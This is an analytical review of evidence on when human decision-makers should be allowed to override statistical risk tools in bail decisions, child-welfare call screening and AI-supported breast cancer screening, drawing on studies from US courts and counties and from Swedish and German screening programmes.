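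The comparison with random release is the most surprising of these findings and the least certain. Defendants whom the judges released had a misconduct rate of 15.9 per cent, while the estimated rate if all defendants had been released was 14.7 per cent. Since the judges released 83 per cent of defendants, these figures imply that only about 9 per cent of those they jailed would have misbehaved. A different way of fitting the line gives 13.5 per cent for all defendants, which would lower the figure for the jailed group to about 2 per cent. It is hard to believe that judges who could see criminal records jailed such safe people, especially as they were far more likely to detain someone the tool had marked as high-risk. Raising the estimate for all defendants by one percentage point raises the implied figure for the jailed group by about six.

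The finding that most judges did worse than the tool is more robust. At lower score cut-offs, at least one judge usually released everybody, so less extrapolation is needed. When Angelova and colleagues extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and made cautious assumptions about everyone beyond that point, at least 87 per cent of judges still did worse than the tool. The estimated share who beat the tool is small, but given its standard error, the true share could be near zero or above 20 per cent.

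More accurate judges also tended to be racially fairer. Angelova and colleagues measured fairness by the gap in release rates between white and non-white defendants who were equally likely to misbehave. About a third of the judges had a smaller gap than the tool, and the accurate judges were more likely to be among them. The less accurate judges were therefore probably not trading accuracy for equal treatment.

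### What the better judges used

To study the difference, Angelova and colleagues divided the judges into two groups. They put a judge in the less accurate group if they estimated at least a 90 per cent probability that the judge did worse than the tool, and put all other judges in the more accurate group. The more accurate group can therefore include judges who probably did worse than the tool, such as one with an estimated probability of 80 per cent.

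The more accurate and less accurate judges overrode the tool about equally often, at similar scores and for defendants with similar records. Angelova and colleagues then built models that predicted each group's decisions from the facts the tool used. If the judges had followed these predictions, both groups would have done about equally well, and slightly worse than the tool. The more accurate judges actually did better than their predicted decisions would have, and the less accurate judges did worse. The difference between the groups therefore probably came from private information, or from what judges took to be private information.

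The less accurate judges gave the wrong weight to some facts in the pretrial report. They were much less likely than the other judges to release people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, though neither fact predicted misconduct well. They were more likely to release people with an officer's warning on file or a charge of violence against an adult, both of which did predict it. In a survey, they rated demographic factors such as race as far more important than the other judges did. The more accurate judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and what the defendant could afford to pay.

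The more and less accurate judges also reacted differently to events unrelated to the defendant. After hearing the case of someone arrested for a grave violent crime while out on release, usually granted by a different judge, the less accurate judges released other defendants 5.6 percentage points less often over the next four shifts. The more accurate judges barely changed. Meehl warned clinicians about a similar failing, seeing "broken legs" (exceptional facts that justify overruling a formula) everywhere, though these judges were reacting to facts about a different defendant.

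The more accurate judges may also have had better results because of the conditions they set. They were 9.3 points more likely to require drug or alcohol treatment or testing and 12.8 points more likely to order supervision, while the less accurate judges relied more on money bail. If treatment and supervision prevented some misconduct, part of the judges' apparent skill at prediction was skill at choosing conditions. An agency that wanted to copy these judges would need to know how much each skill contributed, because a better prediction tool would not provide treatment or supervision.

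### Mistakes that private information cannot excuse

A judge who is compared with a tool has two possible defences. He may have had information the tool lacked, or he may have weighed the errors differently. The economist Ashesh Rambachan devised a test that allows for both. In *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) applied it to the 25 judges with the most cases in the New York data, who together had heard 243,118 cases.

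Suppose a judge releases some of the defendants a model ranks in the riskiest tenth, and 35 per cent of those he releases miss court. He also jails some defendants from the safest tenth. Based on the records of more lenient judges who saw similar people, at most 20 per cent of those he jailed would have missed court. If he predicted risk accurately and jailed everyone above a fixed level, that level would have to be at least 35 per cent to explain the releases and at most 20 per cent to explain the detentions, which is impossible. Private information could explain why he released one risky-looking person and not another, but not why the average risk of those he released exceeds the level at which he jails people.

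After a correction for the number of tests, at least 20 per cent of the judges failed. Their mistakes were in the safest and riskiest fifths, where they treated people as more alike than they were. In the middle of the range, every judge's decisions passed. A judge fails the test only when no private information and no cost ratio could justify his decisions, so the 20 per cent is a minimum and is consistent with the 90 per cent in the other city. When Rambachan and Ludwig counted new arrests as well as missed court dates, the minimum rose to 64 per cent.

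The test depends on an assumption about which facts may change how bad a judge considers an unnecessary detention. Rambachan and Ludwig allowed this to vary with the defendant's race, age or the seriousness of the charge, but not with anything else. A judge who was reluctant to jail married people could fail the test while predicting well, if married defendants were also more likely to miss court.

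They also simulated using a statistical rule in place of the judges who failed. For most of the weights they gave to an unnecessary detention, the rule did better than these judges under the least favourable assumptions about the missing outcomes. But when the weight was between 0.3 and 0.8 on their scale, the rule did no better or did worse. Proving that a judge makes mistakes therefore does not show that a particular rule should replace that judge.

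### How a recommendation changes the cost of a mistake

Judges may also follow or reject a tool for reasons that have little to do with risk. Kentucky judges could already see a defendant's predicted risk level when a new policy in June 2011 added a recommendation against money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. The method of calculating risk stayed the same. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) compares the change in low- and moderate-risk cases with the change in high-risk cases, which received no new recommendation.

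Decisions not to set money bail rose by about 50 per cent among low- and moderate-risk defendants. Some of this rise may have come from judges who had ignored the risk levels until the policy required them to look. Albright estimated that judges had already used the levels in about 80 per cent of cases, and adjusted for the rest. For defendants close to the line between moderate and high risk, the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent. It also affected decisions about people with no risk factors who faced minor charges, whose low risk must have been obvious to any judge.

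Albright argues that a recommendation protects the judge. A judge who releases someone against the tool's advice takes the blame if that person commits a crime, but the tool's designers share the blame if it recommended release. The findings fit this account, though Albright didn't observe blame directly. Judges may also have read the recommendation as the state's official view of how lenient they should be.

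In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote, then returned to their usual rate shortly afterwards. Misconduct by defendants hardly changed. How often an agency's staff agree with a tool may therefore partly reflect how exposed to criticism they feel.

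### Why the bail studies point in different directions

In Dane County, the tool's recommendations would have produced more false alarms than the judge's decisions did, while in the mid-Atlantic city the tool did better than most judges on both kinds of error. Both findings can be right, partly because the analysts tested the tool differently in each place. In the city, they compared each judge with the tool set to release the same share of defendants. In Dane County, they used the recommendations as the county's formula produced them, and the formula recommended cash bail far more often than the judge imposed it.

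Suppose that 200 of 1,000 defendants would misbehave if released. The judge releases 750. Following the tool could mean releasing the same number or, at its official cut-off, only 640.

| Rule | Released | Misses | False alarms | Cost at ratio 1 | Cost at ratio 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 750 | 120 | 170 | 290 | 530 |
| Tool at the judge's release rate | 750 | 105 | 155 | 260 | 470 |
| Tool at its official cut-off | 640 | 85 | 245 | 330 | 500 |

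The tool does better than the judge at equal release rates, whatever the cost ratio, but at its official cut-off it does worse unless the ratio is above about 2.1. The scores are the same in both rows, so an agency that saw only the last row might discard a tool that only needed a different cut-off. Imai and colleagues had already suggested in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, their first analysis of the Dane County trial, that the recommendations were needlessly severe unless a county considered misconduct very harmful.

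Severity is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because a stricter cut-off should at least reduce misses, and the Dane County tool's misses were mostly no different from the judge's, as far as the data could show. Its scores may have ranked local defendants less well than the city's home-made tool ranked defendants there. No pretrial tool ranks people very well. Given a random defendant who misbehaved and a random one who did not, a perfect tool would always score the first higher, and a useless one would do so half the time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools, including Dane County's, which did so between 64 and 73 per cent of the time. A well-informed judge may therefore be able to do better.

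The judge in Dane County was probably better informed, because he heard a prosecutor and a defence lawyer argue about the defendant, while the city's judges mostly decided from a report. He was also only one judge. If a tenth of judges can beat a tool, a county may happen to have one of them, and its results will be weak evidence about a neighbouring county.

The studies also defined harsh decisions differently. In Dane County, any cash bail counted as harsh, but in the city a defendant who paid bail counted as released. The city's judges set money conditions for 37 per cent of the people released, or about 31 per cent of all defendants. By Dane County's definition, they would have been harsh in nearly half of all cases, compared with 16 per cent for a tool that never recommended money bail. That tool would have looked much more lenient than the judges, whereas Dane County's tool looked more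 severe than its judges.

The city's evidence is relevant when an agency is deciding whether to let staff overrule a tool it has already set to an acceptable level of severity. The Dane County evidence is relevant to whether an agency should hand decisions to a specific tool with a specific cut-off, a choice that requires it to decide how much weight to put on false alarms.

### Could only the better judges have the power to override?

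If only a minority of judges improve on the tool, an agency could let those judges override it and require the rest to follow its recommendations. This would work only if the agency could tell the two groups apart in advance.

There is some evidence that the difference lasts. Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, and looked at the 54 judges with at least 100 cases in each half. If a judge's earlier record predicted a misconduct rate one point higher than the tool's, the judge's rate in the later half was 0.69 points higher on average, which luck alone would not produce.

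A judge's background is much less useful. Experience, sex, race, party, a law degree and past work as a prosecutor did not predict accuracy, and neither did how often the judge overrode the tool. Judges who had been police officers were 24.6 percentage points less likely to be in the more accurate group, but with so many characteristics tested, one result that strong could easily arise by chance. It would be a poor reason to deny former officers a power that other judges have.

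That leaves the judge's own record, which takes a long time to build up. The average judge in the city had about 610 cases in nearly three and a half years and released about 500 of the defendants. A misconduct rate based on 500 people has a standard error of about 1.6 points from chance alone, which is larger than the better group's average advantage over the tool. To halve that error, the agency would need about four times as many cases, which would take nearly 14 years. Courts with heavier caseloads could collect enough cases sooner, since each of the 25 New York judges heard at least 5,000 in five years. An agency could also act on its best estimate, as long as it accepted that it would let some of the wrong judges overrule the tool.

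Letting the more accurate judges continue to override the risk score may add little benefit. Ending all overrides would reduce misconduct by 2.4 points at the judges' existing release rates. The averages for the two groups of judges fit that overall figure if the more accurate group handled about 22 per cent of cases. In that case, letting that group keep its overrides would reduce misconduct by about another 0.3 points, and probably less, because Angelova and colleagues used the same outcomes to sort the judges and to measure their advantage. But where the law requires a person to make the decision, an agency can't simply end overrides, so identifying the better judges becomes more attractive.

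Once judges must follow the tool, the agency can also no longer tell from their records whether they have improved, and new judges never build a record. The agency could ask these judges to write down what they would have done, but it would learn the outcome only where the tool recommended release. To learn about cases where the tool recommended detention and the judge would have released the defendant, it would have to let the judge's decision stand in a random sample of them.

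Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching judges which facts outside the tool's data deserve attention, such as whether a defendant can afford the bail. Nobody in the city tested this. It would at least keep the same rules in every courtroom, so a defendant's chance of having the tool's recommendation overruled would not depend on whether his judge was allowed to overrule it.

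## Child-protection calls in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania

Since August 2016, Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, has used a risk score to help decide which reports about children to investigate. The results of these decisions are harder to check than those of bail decisions. A court records whether a released defendant returns to court, but when a call screener closes a report, the county may learn nothing more about the child's safety unless someone reports the family again.

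### How the county handles a call

Pennsylvania law requires an investigation of every report of abuse, including physical and sexual abuse. The county may choose whether to investigate reports of neglect, truancy or parental drug use, which make up about four in five of all reports. The county screens a report in by sending an investigator to the family, or screens it out by closing it without an investigation.

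The caller says what happened and names the child, the suspected adult and anyone else involved. The screener checks these details against official records and adds other members of the household. The screener can also look up each person's history, including earlier reports and any criminal record, but there are hundreds of items and the office makes more than 80 screening decisions a day. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool condenses these records into a score from 1 to 20. The screener therefore has both the caller's account and the records that the tool summarises.

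The county's Department of Human Services (DHS) runs the tool, which developers built from nearly 77,000 reports made between 2010 and 2014, using 800 recorded features (Allegheny County DHS, 2024). The first version predicted both further reports and the child's removal from home. The county later stopped predicting further reports because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect. The tool now estimates the chance that a judge will order the child's removal within two years. On its public page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, the county instead describes the score as the likelihood that a child will experience harm within two years, which is not the same outcome as court-ordered removal.

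Under the original rules, a removal score of 18 or more for any child in the family produced a "mandatory screen-in". Despite the name, the screener could still close the report with a supervisor's approval. Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) describes the label as a default, which staff followed in only 61 per cent of cases between December 2016 and November 2018.

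By April 2024 the county had a default decision at each end of the scale. If the score is 18 to 20 and at least one child is under 16, the software displays "high-risk protocol" and selects an investigation by default. If the score is 1 to 12 and every child is at least seven, it displays "low-risk protocol" and selects closure. The screener sees the score only when neither protocol applies, and in those cases there is no default. Supervisors can override either default, and the county says they regularly do. The investigator who visits the family never sees the score.

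### A fault that produced wrong scores

For part of the tool's first years, screeners saw some wrong scores because database queries returned zeros for facts that were in the records, such as a family's earlier involvement with child welfare. The county disclosed the fault, and De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used it in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* to test whether people notice when a tool is wrong.

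The researchers compared two scores for each call, the one the screener saw and the one the tool should have produced. For most calls, the two scores were the same or close. The researchers excluded calls that the law required the county to investigate and calls about families with an open investigation, which left 11,802 reports. They compared decisions made from August 2016 to December 2017 with decisions made in the 19 months before the county began using the tool.

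The tool could display a score of 13 for a family that should have scored 18, for example because it had counted the family's earlier reports as zero. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, screeners investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose score was too low and about 30 per cent of the others. If they had relied only on the displayed score, they would have treated the two groups alike, so they must have known something about the first group that the score left out.

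Staff were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They clearly investigated such calls less often only in the highest band of displayed scores. Staff overrode 34 per cent of all mandatory labels they saw and 43 per cent of those that appeared by mistake. They still investigated most of the calls with a mistaken label, although some of those families may have warranted a visit anyway.

The outcomes of the visits suggest that the screeners were right to investigate the families whose scores were too low. Among investigated calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the county opened a case for more than half of the families whose score was too low and for 15 per cent of the rest. The investigators made these decisions without seeing the score.

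This is evidence only that screeners had information that a broken tool lacked. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that screeners could still open the original records, which showed the missing facts correctly, and had learned to read those records before the tool existed. They may have corrected the score using the same data that a working tool would have used. The study therefore gives a good reason to keep people who can read the records in the process, in case the tool fails. It gives much less reason to think that those people judge risk better than a working tool, because it uses the score a working tool would have given to measure risk.

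The screen-in rate for calls with a correct removal score of 18 or more rose from 58 per cent before the tool to 71 per cent afterwards. This rise is hard to explain. If the mandatory label had caused it, screeners should have screened in a smaller share of the calls that wrongly lacked the label, but the rate was about the same whatever score they saw, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low. Screeners may have learned from other calls which kinds of family history lead to high scores, or the calls affected by the fault may have been more alarming for other reasons.

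### Racial disparity under the tool and under the workers

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng et al., 2022) compared the decisions screeners made with the tool's help to those the tool would have made alone. The county then told the researchers that they had used the wrong dataset and sent a corrected one. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng et al., 2022) repeated every calculation with the corrected data. The table uses that data to show the share of children who would be investigated under each rule. The last row is derived from the researchers' counts of children who met the threshold for a mandatory label.

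| Rule | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Tool alone, investigating all high scores | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Tool alone, investigating only mandatory labels | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 points |

Stapleton and colleagues use the rule in the third row to represent the tool. Under that rule, 58 per cent of all children would have been investigated, compared with about 47 per cent of Black and white children under the workers, so its severity might explain part of the larger gap. But under the stricter threshold in the last row, far fewer children would be investigated than under the workers and the gap is still larger, so severity alone can't account for the difference.

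The workers reduced the disparity only in comparison with a tool that never decided alone. Their own gap hardly changed when the tool arrived.

The accuracy ranking of the tool and the workers reversed with the new data, which excluded different calls, so it is a poor basis for policy. In the original analysis, the tool alone was right for 51.0 per cent of children and the workers for 46.5 per cent. In the corrected analysis, the tool was right for 48.4 per cent and the workers for 50.4 per cent. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that nobody could tell from these data which was more accurate, even when judged by the outcomes the tool predicts.

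The workers also thought those outcomes were the wrong test of their decisions. In separate interviews and observations, which Allegheny County DHS summarises, Anna Kawakami and colleagues found that screeners used the details of an allegation to work out what was causing trouble in a family, then decided whether to rely on the score. They did not know which facts the tool used or how it weighed them, and some reran it with slightly different data to find out. Some also felt pressure to follow it, or were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing.

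*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) analysed verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions, in which they gave similar reasons. They paid attention to very high and very low scores and disregarded those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they said that the tool put too much weight on the past and lacked context, and they seldom changed their decisions to match it. These reasons imply that caseworkers know things the tool does not, and only the outcomes of the cases in which they disagreed with it could show whether they are correct.

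### Evidence of gains in Allegheny County

The county's strongest claims for the tool rest on comparisons over time. A Stanford University team compared about 31,000 children from before the tool was in use with about 20,000 from October 2019 to March 2021. The team used as a control the reports that the law requires the county to investigate, since the tool played no part in the decision to investigate them.

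According to Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, Phase 2* (2024), the county investigated low-scoring children less often after the change and high-scoring children substantially more often. Fewer of the children it investigated were reported again within six months, while repeat reports increased in the control group. This is probably the evaluation's best evidence that decisions improved.

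The other results are harder to attribute to the tool. The share of investigations that led to an open case fell by 20 per cent, but it also fell by 18.4 per cent in the control group. Removals fell by a statistically significant amount among children the tool had scored, and by a smaller, statistically insignificant amount in the control group. The county takes this as a sign that the tool may have helped, but a significant fall in one group and an insignificant fall in the other do not establish that the groups differed. The pandemic and several policy changes also came between the two periods.

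Allegheny County DHS cites a before-and-after comparison in which the gap in screen-in rates between Black and white children with the highest scores shrank from 10.6 to 1.8 percentage points. Stapleton and colleagues found a gap of about seven points both before and after the tool arrived, but they studied a different period and compared all Black children with all white children, not just those with similar scores. When workers follow scores more closely, they treat children with the same score more alike. But more Black children have high scores, so the same change also increases the number of Black families that the county investigates. An agency has to decide which of the two gaps it wants to close, because a tool can narrow one while leaving the other unchanged.

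### A randomised trial in Colorado

The best evidence that such a tool can help children comes from Larimer County, Colorado. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) randomized which families' scores social workers could see. The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children. Families who were reported again kept their original assignment.

The tool was similar to Allegheny County's and came from some of the same developers. It gave each child a score from 1 to 20 for the risk of removal within two years, based on records that workers could also look up. It did not use the current allegation. Teams of about five workers heard the caller's report read aloud, checked the score if it was available, and talked until they agreed. They recorded a score in at least 73 per cent of the cases where they could see one.

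Grimon and Mills measured harm using hospital records, which neither the workers nor the tool's developers had produced. Injury admissions fell by 21 per cent, from about 17 to 13 per 100 children. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 7 per cent of the time (p = 0.068). An index that combined six kinds of hospital visit fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). The researchers had specified the six kinds of visit in advance, but not the index. All six changed in the direction of less harm, though none of the changes was significant at the usual 5 per cent level. It is reasonable to believe that the tool reduced harm, but the size of the reduction is very uncertain.

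Teams investigated about 30 per cent of families with or without the tool, but the tool changed which families they chose. They did not investigate high-scoring children more often, so the gains did not come from following the scores. When teams had the tool, the children whose cases they closed had fewer of the hospital visits counted in the index, and investigators found injuries more often in the families they visited. Teams also mentioned custody, siblings and recent changes more often in their notes, and nearly all the benefit was in complicated cases. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved workers from piecing together a family's history and let them concentrate on whether the new report changed the assessment.

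If that is right, an agency that measured the tool's success by how often staff agreed with it or overrode it would have found almost nothing in Larimer County.

The trial had no group in which the tool decided alone, so Grimon and Mills estimated how it would have done. They supposed that the county investigated the 30 per cent of children with the highest scores. They also assumed, in the tool's favour, that if workers had investigated a child outside that group, the child would have been just as well off without the visit. For realistic effects of an investigation, workers using the tool still did slightly better than the tool alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. This result is weaker than their conclusion that people with the tool outperform the tool alone, but the evidence gives no good reason to take the decision away from the workers.

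They also considered a rule like Allegheny County's, which would require an investigation above a certain score. Without the tool, children who scored 20 and whose cases the teams closed went on to have hospital records about 0.6 standard deviations worse than average on the index. With the tool, the gap was about 0.1. Compulsory investigations might therefore have helped teams that could not see the scores, but would have added little for teams that could. Allegheny County both tells its screeners when a score is high and sets a default, and the default may have less effect than the information.

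The findings on disparity are less certain than Allegheny County DHS suggests. Its comparison of studies marks the Colorado reductions as statistically significant. In the February 2026 version of their paper, Grimon and Mills estimate that the tool cut differences in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income by 50 to 80 per cent, but none of these reductions is statistically distinguishable from zero. They trace an earlier, highly significant result to a software error. They also found that the tool removed a large gap in investigations between Black children and others with low scores, but the trial included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups in that comparison had little more than 20.

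As in Pittsburgh, following the tool alone would have produced wider gaps than workers produced when they used it. It would also have led to investigations of more Hispanic and low-income children than workers chose on their own. Because the two tools share a design, they are not independent evidence about tools in general. But the results suggest that a score built mainly on a family's past contact with public agencies will concentrate investigations on the families with the most contact.

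### What the county's records cannot settle

Removal from home is a proxy target that the agency's own decisions help determine. A judge must order the removal, which provides some outside check, but a case reaches the judge only if the county has investigated the family and asked for an order.

Let d be the share of reported children who are in serious danger, s the chance that the county investigates such a child, and r the chance that the investigation ends in removal. Leaving aside mistaken removals, the share of children removed is

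d × s × r.

Suppose that in each of two groups of families, 10 per cent of the children are in serious danger, and half of the investigations of endangered children end in removal. If the county investigates 80 per cent of the endangered children in the first group and 40 per cent in the second, it will remove 4 per cent of the children in the first group and 2 per cent in the second. A tool fitted to these records would rate the first group as twice as risky. If screeners followed its scores, they would continue to investigate the first group more, and the new records would seem to confirm the tool's prediction.

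Nobody can tell from removal records how much of the difference between Black and white children's scores arises this way. Some of the tool's 17.9-point gap is warranted if Black children in the county are in danger more often, and part of it repeats the county's past decisions if the county used to investigate their families more readily. Keeping the score from investigators prevents it from directly influencing removals but can't undo the effect of who was investigated in the first place.

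Selective labels make the workers' mistakes equally hard to count. In *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, the first Stanford evaluation, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019) counted a decision to close a report as accurate if nobody reported the child again within two months. But a child could suffer throughout those two months without anyone calling. Outcomes after an investigation are ambiguous too. If the child stays at home, either there was no serious danger or the visit and the services that followed removed the danger.

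Hospital records would help, as they did in Colorado, because doctors record injuries whether or not the county has opened a case. The county could also compare families that score 17 with families that score 18. The two groups should be much alike, except that families scoring 18 get the high-risk default. If the children's later hospital records differed between the groups, the default would probably be the reason.

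The county's public page describes only evaluations from 2018 and 2019, and the 2023 Stanford study covers decisions up to March 2021. The low-risk protocol is the part of the current policy that most needs a new evaluation, because the county can count the high-risk protocol's false alarms but may never learn of the cases the low-risk protocol misses. It could estimate how common these misses are by investigating a small random sample of the reports that the protocol would close, but this would mean intrusive visits to families that neither the screener nor the tool had flagged.

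## Radiologists and AI in breast cancer screening

When Allegheny County closes a report, it may never learn whether the child was safe. Breast screening programmes know more about their mistakes. A biopsy usually shows within weeks whether a woman they called back has cancer, and cancer registries later record many of the cancers they missed. European programmes also had a procedure for disagreements before AI arrived, because they normally have two radiologists read every mammogram (breast X-ray).

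### Double reading and the consensus meeting

*Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) describes how double reading works at Capio Sankt Göran Hospital in Stockholm. Two radiologists each mark the images as normal or abnormal without knowing the other's decision. If both choose normal, the woman receives a negative result. If either chooses abnormal, two radiologists, who may not be the original pair, discuss the images and decide whether to recall her. A recalled woman has further imaging and, if the suspicion remains, a biopsy.

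In Germany, a head radiologist joins the two original readers in a consensus conference. Some other programmes send the images to a third reader for arbitration. In Skåne, in southern Sweden, the second radiologist can see the first one's assessment, so the two readings are not independent.

Double reading finds 6 to 15 per cent more cancers than single reading while keeping recalls low, according to RSNA's *AI Performs Comparably to Human Readers of Mammograms*. But double reading takes a lot of radiologists' time, and many countries have a shortage of radiologists.

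AI can replace the second reader or join the two radiologists as a third reader. It can also sort the images so that only one radiologist reads those that look safe, or alert a radiologist who has just called a suspicious image normal. Dembrower and colleagues tested AI as a reader in the ScreenTrustCAD study. MASAI, a randomised trial in Skåne, tested AI as a sorter. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) gives the trial's screening results for all participants. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of PRAIM, a German study that tested the alert.

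| Study | Design | Women | Cancers found per 1,000, with AI and without | Recalls per 1,000, with AI and without | Radiologists' readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenTrustCAD (AI replaces second reader) | AI and two radiologists read every image | 55,581 | 4.7 and 4.5 | 28.0 and 29.3 | Half as many, before consensus meetings |
| MASAI | Randomised trial | 105,915 | 6.4 and 5.0 | 20.9 and 19.4 | 44% fewer |
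| PRAIM | Radiologists chose when to use AI | 461,818 | 6.7 and 5.7 | 37.4 and 38.3 | Reduction not measured directly |

All three studies found more cancers with AI, and none found a significant increase in recalls. Radiologists always made the final decision on whom to recall, so the results with AI come from aided decisions, or from a mixture of decisions by people and a tool.

### What happened when the AI and the radiologists disagreed in Stockholm

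In ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists and the AI read the images without seeing one another's results. Images flagged by any of the three went to a consensus meeting, where the radiologists could see the AI's score and the areas it had marked. Dembrower and colleagues could therefore work out how many women each combination of readers would have sent to the meeting, and what the meeting decided about them. Subtracting one total from another gives the number of cases in which the readers disagreed.

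| Who flagged the images | Women discussed | Women recalled | Cancers found | Cancers per 100 recalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 1,898 | 87 (4.6%) | 19 | 22 |
| One or both radiologists, but not the AI | 2,840 | 855 (30.1%) | 23 | 2.7 |
| AI and at least one radiologist | 1,264 | 774 (61.2%) | 227 | 29 |

An image that only the AI flagged was about as likely to lead to a cancer diagnosis (1.0 per cent) as one that only radiologists flagged (0.8 per cent). But the radiologists' flags led to nearly ten times as many recalls.

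These counts can also be used to compare rules for handling disagreement, as with the invented agency's 200 cases. Here a false alarm is a recall of a woman who does not have cancer. Under each rule below, the consensus meeting still makes the final decision, but it discusses only the women referred to it under that rule.

| Whose flag sends a woman to the meeting | Cancers found | False alarms |
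|---|---|---|
| The AI's and at least one radiologist's together | 227 | 547 |
| The AI's | 246 | 615 |
| Either radiologist's | 250 | 1,379 |
| Anyone's | 269 | 1,447 |

If a programme considers a missed cancer as bad as fewer than about 3.6 false alarms, it should require both flags. Between 3.6 and 36, it should follow the AI's flags alone, and above 36 it should discuss every flag. Ordinary double reading, in the third row, is not the best rule at any ratio. It finds four more cancers than following the AI alone but raises 764 more false alarms, and the difference in cancers found could be due to chance.

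The comparison leaves out the radiologists' time, although discussing every flag would have meant 46 per cent more consensus discussions than double reading did. The comparison also leaves out any cancers in women who were discussed at the meeting but not recalled, and it assumes that the meeting's decisions would have been the same under a different rule.

Dembrower and colleagues mainly tested a compromise in which the AI replaced the second radiologist. It would have found 261 cancers with 1,295 false alarms, which is more cancers and fewer false alarms than double reading. They were more cautious about having the AI read alone, partly because no doctor would see most of the mammograms. They also wanted any such system to consider earlier mammograms, current symptoms and previous cancers, which otherwise only the radiologists would know about.

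### A sorter and a presumption in southern Sweden

MASAI's AI system, Transpara, scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The radiologists saw the score from the start. For scores of 8 or more, they could also display the AI's marks on suspicious areas after first looking at the mammogram without them.

In the trial's interim report, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) explain that they wanted the scores to influence the radiologists. They expected radiologists to raise fewer false alarms when they knew an image was low-risk, and to miss fewer cancers when they knew it was high-risk. In the final results, there were 772 false alarms with AI and 765 without, and radiologists found 338 cancers with AI and 262 without.

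Radiologists had instructions to recall any woman whose images were in the top 1 per cent of the tool's scores, unless the finding was an obvious false positive. This presumption in favour of the tool applied to 490 women in the interim data. Radiologists recalled 189 of them, of whom 136 had cancer, and departed from the tool's result for the other 301 (61 per cent).

The trial's follow-up suggests that the radiologists were usually right not to recall these women. It counted interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the results. HealthDay's *AI supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval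 cancer rate* (2026) gives the rates as 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. That is about 82 cases among all 53,043 women in the AI group, so at least 219 of the 301 women whom the radiologists did not recall had no interval cancer.

Radiologists rarely found cancer when they recalled women whose images the AI had rated as low-risk. Among the 30,464 women with scores from 1 to 7 in the interim data, radiologists recalled 259 and found six cancers. They recalled some of these women for symptoms the women had reported, such as a lump, which the AI could not take into account.

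MASAI is the strongest evidence that radiologists with AI can do better than two radiologists without it. But because it tested the scores, the marks, the sorting and the instruction together, it cannot show how much each contributed. The randomised comparison also does not show how the AI would have done if radiologists had been required to follow its scores.

A more ambitious kind of sorting would let the AI decide alone when it is confident. Allegretto's *Hybrid AI model shows success in breast cancer screening* reports a 2025 Dutch study of past mammograms in which such a rule would have reduced radiologists' workload by 38 per cent without changing recalls or cancer detection. Radiologists also made more mistakes on the images about which the AI was uncertain, so the rule leaves them with the cases they judge least reliably.

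### PRAIM's alert

The AI system in PRAIM, made by the German company Vara, handled the two directions of disagreement differently. It tagged more than half of all examinations as normal, but a radiologist could still call one of them suspicious and send it to a consensus conference. It classified about 1.5 per cent of examinations as highly suspicious. If a radiologist using the software marked one of these as normal, it displayed an alert outlining the suspicious area, and the radiologist had to reconsider.

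The alert, which Eisemann and colleagues call the safety net, appeared only after the radiologist had made a first decision, which makes it harder to defer to the AI from the outset. But the first decision was not fully independent of the AI, because the list of examinations already showed which ones the AI had tagged as normal.

The AI group comprised 260,739 women whose images at least one radiologist read with the AI software. The AI judged 3,959 of their examinations highly suspicious, and the alert appeared in 2,233 of these. Radiologists changed their assessment after 1,077 alerts and kept it after the other 1,156. The consensus conferences then recalled 541 women, of whom 204 had cancer and 337 did not. That is fewer than three recalls for each cancer, compared with nearly six across the whole AI group.

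Eisemann and colleagues say the programme would otherwise have missed these 204 cancers, but that is true only if the other radiologist had also judged the images normal, since either reader's suspicion was enough to call a conference. Still, the alert probably accounts for much of the increase in detection, about one additional cancer per 1,000 women.

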